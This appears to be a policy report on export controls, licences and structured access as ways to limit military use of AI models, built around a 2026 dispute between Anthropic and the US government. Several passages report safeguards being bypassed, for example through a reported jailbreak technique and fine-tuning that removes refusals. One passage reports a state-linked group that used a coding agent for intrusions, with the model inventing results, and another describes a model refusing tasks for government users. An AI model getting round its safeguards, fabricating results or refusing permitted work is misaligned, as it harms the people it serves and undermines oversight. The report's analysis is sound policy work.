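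Published weights were exempt, and so were private models less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was realistic, because a licence can't stop people from using a file they can already download. But it also meant that a developer would have needed a licence to give its weights to a Brazilian bank, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese armed forces. The rule therefore relied on developers having commercial reasons to keep their best models private.

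Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule that month, before its main obligations took effect, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

### From release to withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review process for advanced models, in which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

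American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic said Washington had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported that they had bypassed some of the safeguards and got Fable to identify software flaws. One official said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

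On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

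The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone, because it could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones. The company's older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for some "trusted partners". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI limited its own new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

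Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safeguard against the reported technique and lists four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt reports of serious misuse or ways around the safeguards
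- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

None of these commitments involves checking the nationality of Fable's users. Officials first responded to their concern with a restriction on foreigners, but the eventual result was better safeguards for everyone and closer government testing.

### Deemed exports and hosted models

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is Commerce's power, reportedly never used before, to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries. The bureau can do this by writing privately to a company, without consulting the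 public first.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, their employer has exported it to India. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Employers can usually apply the rule because they know their employees' immigration status, but AI companies seldom know the status of their customers.

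It is less clear that a customer who uses a model on Anthropic's computers receives an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things officials might be trying to control.

| Object of control | What would count as an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad or giving it to a foreign employee | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
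| Particular outputs | Giving a foreign person an answer that contains controlled information | The company has to judge each answer |
| All access | Letting a foreign person use the model for any purpose | The bureau has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

The June order treated all access as an export. But the bureau's advisory opinions on cloud services exempt remote use that transfers no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests its members thought the bureau didn't have it. The bureau's November rule on rented computing power largely avoids the question of authority over remote access by requiring licences for the chips.

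A legal-technology company with developers in Canada sued the government on 23 June. The company argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce lifted the order a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

### Model outputs as controlled technical data

Controlling a model's outputs comes closer to separating military from civilian use, because the restriction depends on what the model tells someone. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some outputs. American arms-export rules define technical data by what it helps someone do, such as design or produce a weapon, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

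The Law Reform Institute tested this with an expert who had previously classified items under these rules. It asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The test is weak evidence of military uplift because nobody built the equipment to check whether the answers were correct. Wrong answers could have set a weapons engineer back, and correct ones might have taught the engineer nothing new.

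The rules generally exempt published information, and much of a model's knowledge comes from public text. The article gives several reasons why the exemption may not apply. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no single source contains. The arms-export rules also cover only certain forms of publication, such as books on sale or in public libraries, and a private answer to one customer is not one of them. These arguments are persuasive, but someone still has to decide how much a model must add to public facts before its answer needs a licence.

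The article treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, since the company decides who can use it. Civil penalties don't require carelessness, so the company could be liable when a user tricks the model. Yet classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it. Giving the same answer might need no licence to a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to a Russian in Russia.

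A company could avoid this work by blocking whole subjects, but it would then refuse many students and engineers in aerospace and advanced manufacturing. The article recommends that officials focus on the most sensitive fields and consider whether foreign models give equivalent answers. This would lose much less benefit than a ban on foreign users would.

Even ideal output controls would address only direct help with weapons. A plan for delivering an army's fuel is not normally controlled technical data, even if it is very useful to the army. Output controls are also a poor fit for cybersecurity, the subject of the June order, because the same explanation of a software flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it.

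### Nationality as a test

The June order based the licence requirement on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably determine, although it could see what they asked its models. A Canadian repairing payroll software needed a licence, but only Anthropic's own safeguards could stop an American from using the models to plan a cyberattack, because Americans did not need one.

Officials had reason to worry about foreign intelligence services using hosted models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that the company confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group pretended to be testing security and left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the model, which found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen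 data. The model also invented some results that people had to check.

A few of the intrusions succeeded. This is better evidence of uplift from AI access than the government has published for chip sales to China. But the group used ordinary commercial accounts and lied about its purpose. It could presumably have lied about its nationality too, so a licence requirement would have stopped it only if Anthropic had strong identity checks.

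An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the legal provision Lutnick cited concerns only military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals in general. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government had some reason to look beyond the listed countries, because Anthropic did not offer its models in China and a Chinese operator would probably connect through another country. That could justify checks on suspicious accounts in third countries, but not treating every foreign user as equally risky.

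The 26 June release used a better test. Officials approved named organisations and let their foreign employees use Mythos, so an Indian engineer at an approved American power company could help defend the company. But all the approved organisations were American, and a French power company with the same need still had to wait.

### Allied defenders

In early June the European Union had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Within days the order became an obstacle to that access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to withdraw the order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

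The end of the order did not fully restore access. Fable returned to users worldwide, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, see this as a lasting danger for American allies. Washington acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Attackers could still use open-weight models or misuse commercial accounts, so an ally could lose its best defensive tools while its enemies kept ones nearly as good.

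The immediate harm was probably smaller than this suggests. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that other models were good enough for most European work, except some cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe the danger as mainly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

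Their stronger point is about trust. After years in which the United States could degrade or deny GPS, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Few allies could do the same with AI, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced models, according to the two researchers. A government that wants a fallback will more likely run open-weight models on its own computers, and many of the best are Chinese. If the order pushes allies to do this, American companies will lose customers and Washington will lose influence, without any military becoming weaker.

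The law professor Théodore Christakis disputes the claim that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been a disproportionate response to one. American users lost Fable too, which supports his view of the motive. But a hospital or power company that depends on a model also has to plan for losing access by accident.

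### The case for a quick pause

The best argument for the order is that it was fast and, unlike a chip sale or the publication of weights, reversible. Anthropic turned off its hosted models within hours and later turned them back on. For 18 days no foreign service could use Fable to attack anyone, and engineers had time to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic repaired the safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extremely strong. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, so some beneficial access was still lost after the models returned.

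It is harder to establish that the repair required a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened before the order. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw Fable. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that revealed minor, previously known flaws.

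Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, the reported technique gave a foreign service almost no military uplift, because the service could have used another model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but it named the models, so others can check the result. The government has published no comparable test.

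A technique that removed all of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards would have been much more serious. In July, British and American government evaluators compared Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models whose safeguards they had disabled. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control of a program by exploiting a known flaw | 0 of 41 tasks | About 20 of 41 |
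| Completed a simulated attack on a company network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 |

A foreign service with full access to such a closed model would therefore gain abilities it could not download elsewhere. If officials did not know how much the technique could unlock, this possibility could justify turning Fable off for a few days while experts investigated. It is a weaker reason for keeping Fable off for 18 days once officials could compare it with other models. It also doesn't explain why the order included Mythos. Mythos users already had the stronger capabilities by design, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new.

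The government issued the order with fewer checks than an ordinary licence application receives. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Four members of Congress had already asked whether other models had the same capability and whether officials had judged them by the same standard. Critics also had reason to suspect that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing some military uses of its models.

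William Reinsch, who ran American export controls in the 1990s, doubts that any technical fix can be permanent. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he also warns that strict controls encourage buyers to find other suppliers, as they did with fast computers and encryption. Anthropic agrees that probably no company can make a model impossible to trick. If any successful trick justified a shutdown, the government would have to withdraw every advanced model.

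Officials therefore need a way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs and how easily others could find the technique. The first score is close to a measure of military uplift, and an independent laboratory could estimate it by giving the same tasks to other models. Anthropic published such a comparison for the Amazon technique, but only on 30 June, the day the order ended.

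## Bans on military use in licences and contracts

AI developers have also tried to restrict military use through their licences and contracts. Meta banned all military use of its open-weight Llama models, but researchers tied to the Chinese armed forces used one anyway. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for nearly all purposes, with two exceptions. The Pentagon rejected those exceptions and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

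### The Llama licence

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone who accepted its licence could download the weights and train them further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. The licence came with a policy that prohibited espionage and "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications".

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a Chinese paper from that June in which six researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues. Some of the researchers were from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They meant the resulting model, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and support operational decisions. They said it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT was in service. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers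 at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for aircraft.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice-president, doubted that ChatBIT had achieved much with so little data, since large models are trained on trillions of words. Her argument is not entirely convincing, because fine-tuning only has to adapt abilities a model already has. But the military uplift was probably small anyway, because Chinese companies had published models of a similar size by the end of 2023 and the researchers could have managed without Llama.

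Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. Meta named more than a dozen partner companies, so it had presumably been planning this for some time. It also made an exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 it added several other allies, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

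Before Meta made exceptions to its ban on military use of Llama, the ban had mainly restrained organisations that take legal terms seriously. An American arms maker's lawyers would have told it not to use Llama, but China's Academy of Military Science ignored the licence. When it made the exceptions, Meta largely stopped trying to separate civilian from military use and began to separate friendly armed forces from others.

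### Chinese armed forces and Chinese models

DeepSeek's original licence for its V3 model also prohibited military use. In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models on similarly permissive terms. The Chinese armed forces can therefore use very capable models without breaking a licence.

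Public reports that they do so vary a great deal in quality.

| Reported | System | Evidence | Known to be in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | ChatBIT, an intelligence assistant built on Llama | Research paper | No |
| March 2025 | A version of R1 that suggests treatments at an army hospital | Hospital announcement | Approved for use, results unknown |
| October 2025 | A self-driving support vehicle from the arms maker Norinco, said to run on DeepSeek | Manufacturer's publicity | No |
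| October 2025 | A DeepSeek system for assessing battlefield scenarios | University researchers' own claims | No |
| October 2025 | Various systems the armed forces wanted to buy | A dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen | No |

The tenders come from a Reuters review of Chinese military documents. An American official had told Reuters in June 2025 that procurement records for the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. These records are good evidence of demand, but they do not show that a supplier delivered anything. DeepSeek was also so fashionable in China in early 2025 that a unit might have named it without a clear purpose. On the other hand, a secret programme would not appear in public tenders.

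Evidence of military uplift is even thinner. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their battlefield system assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is of little use if the assessments are wrong.

The army hospital is the clearest case of actual use. According to the South China Morning Post, it approved a version of R1 with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek published only one R1 model of that size, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3. If the hospital used that one, an American model reached the Chinese armed forces through a Chinese company that openly published a version of it. But helping a doctor treat a soldier's pneumonia is not the kind of military use most people want to prevent.

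### Enforcement after a download

Meta can't enforce its ban unless it finds out that someone has broken it. A model the size of ChatBIT takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on a memory stick and runs on one good workstation without an internet connection, so Meta gets no sign that anyone is using it. Reuters learned about ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper about it.

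Meta could then end the licence, which would require the user to delete the model, or sue in California, whose courts the licence specifies. Neither step would remove the model from a computer in Beijing. Meta could block Chinese users from downloading the next version from its website, but anyone who had downloaded it could send them a copy.

Safeguards trained into a model do little to prevent military use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites findings by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. Often an army would not need to remove them, since requests to translate a repair manual or plan a delivery route would not normally trigger a refusal.

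The largest models require more equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. That fits on a portable drive, but running the model takes about 16 H200 chips, or two standard servers. The Harbin Institute of Technology's six A100s could hold only about a third of it. Still, 16 chips is far fewer than the 75,000 that Washington approved for individual Chinese companies, so limits on national chip totals would not keep Kimi K3 from an army.

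### How far open models trail closed ones

A government that keeps a foreign army from using a closed model denies the army only that model's advantage over the best open model it can download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

Suppose that on 1 January a government stops a foreign navy from using the world's best hosted model. If open models remain about six months behind in hacking ability, the navy can download an equally capable one in July. For translating documents or drafting supply plans, an open model may already be good enough, so the navy would lose almost nothing. The availability of open models therefore limits what licence orders, identity checks and safeguards on hosted models can achieve.

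A few months can still matter, especially in cybersecurity. If a new model finds a serious flaw in widely used software in January, and engineers fix it by March, an attacker who gets an equally good model in July can't exploit the flaw on any system whose owner installed the fix. A missile designer who has to wait until July loses much less, because a missile takes years to develop.

The lag is an average, so open models may match closed ones at one task and be a year behind at another. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Chip controls could lengthen the lag, because Moonshot and DeepSeek need chips to train their next models. Controls on who may use American models cannot lengthen it directly, though they can keep the newest models from the people they restrict.

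### The Kimi K3 test

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

The first used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never took full control of a program, while the strongest closed models did so for about half the flaws.

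The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Breaking into all of it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. However, a real company might notice the first few attempts, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Repeated attempts are also less likely to help with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 never fully succeeded.

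The closed models ran without their usual safeguards. A member of the public who asked one of those models to attack a network might get a refusal, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker who can't get around a closed model's safeguards.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the two institutes published their results. It later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found, in a separate analysis, that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk during the year.

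### The dispute over open release

The argument for restricting open release is that nobody can reverse it. A company can switch off a hosted model if it discovers a dangerous ability in it. Anthropic disabled two models within hours in June 2026, although it did so under a government order. Once a model is published, the company can only warn people about such an ability. Publication also gives the model to every army at once, including those that no company would accept as customers.

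Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction would backfire unless governments offered a supervised alternative. On this view, people who lost access to open models would turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial copies, where nobody could monitor them. Restriction would also hurt poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so for many others a small open model that runs on ordinary servers is the main way to have AI they control.

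The point about lost benefit is strong, but the evidence that users would move somewhere worse is weaker, because little of it concerns model weights. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Office workers' use of chatbots against company rules is poor evidence of what an army would do. The Chinese armed forces were also running models on their own computers while open release was unrestricted, so a restriction could hardly make their use less visible.

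Gomes also points out that closed models can lose their safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the examples and close the account, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

The choice is different for one country acting alone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American companies such as Meta pioneered the release of open models, but Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it. If Washington had banned American companies from publishing weights, a foreign army could still have downloaded a leading Chinese model. The ban would have harmed American users and companies while barely limiting the army. A joint restriction by the United States and China could work much better, but both would have to agree to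 it.

Allies have a further reason to oppose restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep open models in case they lose access to American ones, although they consider this fallback more politically exposed than people assume. A developer could also remove hazardous knowledge from a model before publishing it, which would preserve most of the benefit if the removal lasted.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

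American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic supplied special versions called Claude Gov and allowed some uses that it forbade ordinary customers. By January 2026 these extra uses included offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

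In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on autonomous attacks and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could learn about Americans from their data.

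Anthropic could not have enforced either ban by technical means. The Pentagon and its contractors ran the models, and Anthropic could not see their requests, nor could it change or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Like the Western governments that sold machines to the Soviet Union, Anthropic would have had to rely largely on the buyer's promise to comply. It had some leverage because it could refuse to supply the next version.

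The Pentagon worried about that leverage. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company to request an exception. A commander has good reason to dislike such an arrangement mid-operation. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

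On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

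### The August and September rulings

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
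| Court's view of the motive | The government was punishing criticism | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different definitions explain much of the conflict. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

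The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government justified the designation with a four-page memo whose author complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the memo's author wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

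Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit's explanation for the designation. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a share of a $200 million contract in July 2025 even though the company had called for limits on military AI for years. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only after the company refused the contract term.

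The timeline is good evidence that the refusal ended the relationship, but it explains much less about why Hegseth also told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government later retreated from that position. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Justice Department lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for other work.

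Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's think tank supports the administration's position, but the concern is reasonable. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The legal dispute was about whether it could also label a supplier a security risk.

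The September ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

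### When a supplier's influence is itself a risk

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from the company's own account of how it builds Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The dispute over the January operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority did not find that Anthropic meant any harm.

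The majority read the 2018 law broadly enough to cover this. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

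Anthropic replied that it had no hidden access or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon could not keep using one version forever, and that Anthropic could add restrictions each time it trained a new one. This point is serious because AI improves quickly and a military customer depends on the supplier's future choices.

But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, and they could reject one that refused too much. Testing would reduce the risk, but it would probably miss some refusals that occur only in rare situations. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and uncertainty of examining every use.

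The reasoning also applies to other major developers. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main difference was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

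In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress meant to stop deliberate and deceptive sabotage, such as hidden spying functions, not restrictions that a supplier states openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower purpose.

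The Pentagon would avoid much of its problem by using an open-weight model. The developer could still train restrictions into the model, but the Pentagon could remove many of them by fine-tuning and keep the model indefinitely. For the same reason, Meta could not stop the Academy of Military Science from using Llama.

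## Structured access: vetted users, hosted models and shared results

Meta and Anthropic could not enforce the limits in their licences and contracts because other people ran the models. Structured access avoids this problem by keeping the model on the provider's computers. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured access* as an alternative to publishing models. Shevlane wanted providers to control how people use a system and whether they can copy or alter it.

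The provider can also cap how many requests each customer sends, and change its limits as it learns more. But some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, and others reach the model through another company's platform. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it might restrict its most permissive models in such cases, because it knows less about who is using them and why.

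### How much ability each form hands over

Structured access covers several arrangements, and providers can also share AI's benefits without giving anyone access to a model. The table starts with the arrangements that transfer the least capability.

| Form | What the recipient gets | What the provider can observe | Military use that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or finished results | Revenue, a software patch, a flood forecast | Everything it produces | Little, unless the result itself is useful to an army |
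| Single-purpose application | Answers to one kind of question | Each question | Military questions of the same kind |
| Filtered general model | Help with most tasks | Each request | Translation, planning and ordinary software |
| Less restricted model for vetted users | Help with sensitive tasks too | Each request and a verified identity | Sensitive help for anyone who deceives the vetting |
| Computing power | The means to train or run any model | How much the customer uses, and when | Almost anything |

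The order is approximate, because the subject matters as much as the form of access. An application that only finds software flaws could help an attacker more than a general model that refuses to discuss them.

### Differential access for cyber defenders

Companies have developed structured access furthest in cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers need much the same help, so if a provider refuses everyone, hospitals and banks go without it. A foreign intelligence service may still get the same tools by using an open-weight model, stealing a model or building its own. Differential access tries to give defenders a head start by controlling who gets which abilities and how soon.

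The developer first measures what the model can do and decides what it wants to protect, such as widely used open-source software. It then rates possible users by how securely they could handle the model and how many people depend on them. It promotes access to low-risk abilities as widely as possible, with subsidies if necessary. For medium-risk abilities, it admits users whose identity it has checked and monitors what they do. It denies the most dangerous abilities to everyone by default, but makes exceptions for a few defenders.

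The hardest case is an organisation that many people depend on but that has weak security, such as a small hospital. Giving it a powerful hacking model would be risky because an intruder could take over its account. The developer can instead supply the model to a security company that protects many hospitals. For the most dangerous models, a few trusted operators could attack the hospital's systems with its permission and give it a list of weaknesses, so that it benefits without using the model.

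Differential access separates defenders from attackers, but it doesn't separate civilian users from military ones, because armies also have computers to defend. A provider may be glad to help an ally's army do this, but better defences for a rival's army are still military uplift.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company would initially limit its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of users rather than release it to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find flaws in important software, as would more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years.

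Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and published enough figures to show how many findings became repairs:

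| Stage, at 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the 530 reported flaws, 175 went to maintainers who had asked for reports without waiting for further checks, and only the model had rated these. The 530 are therefore not simply a subset of the row above.

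About 14% of the reported flaws therefore had a known patch. Anthropic said this was partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that the volunteers who maintain much open-source software were overwhelmed, and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies repairing their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable, publicly available model, were much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

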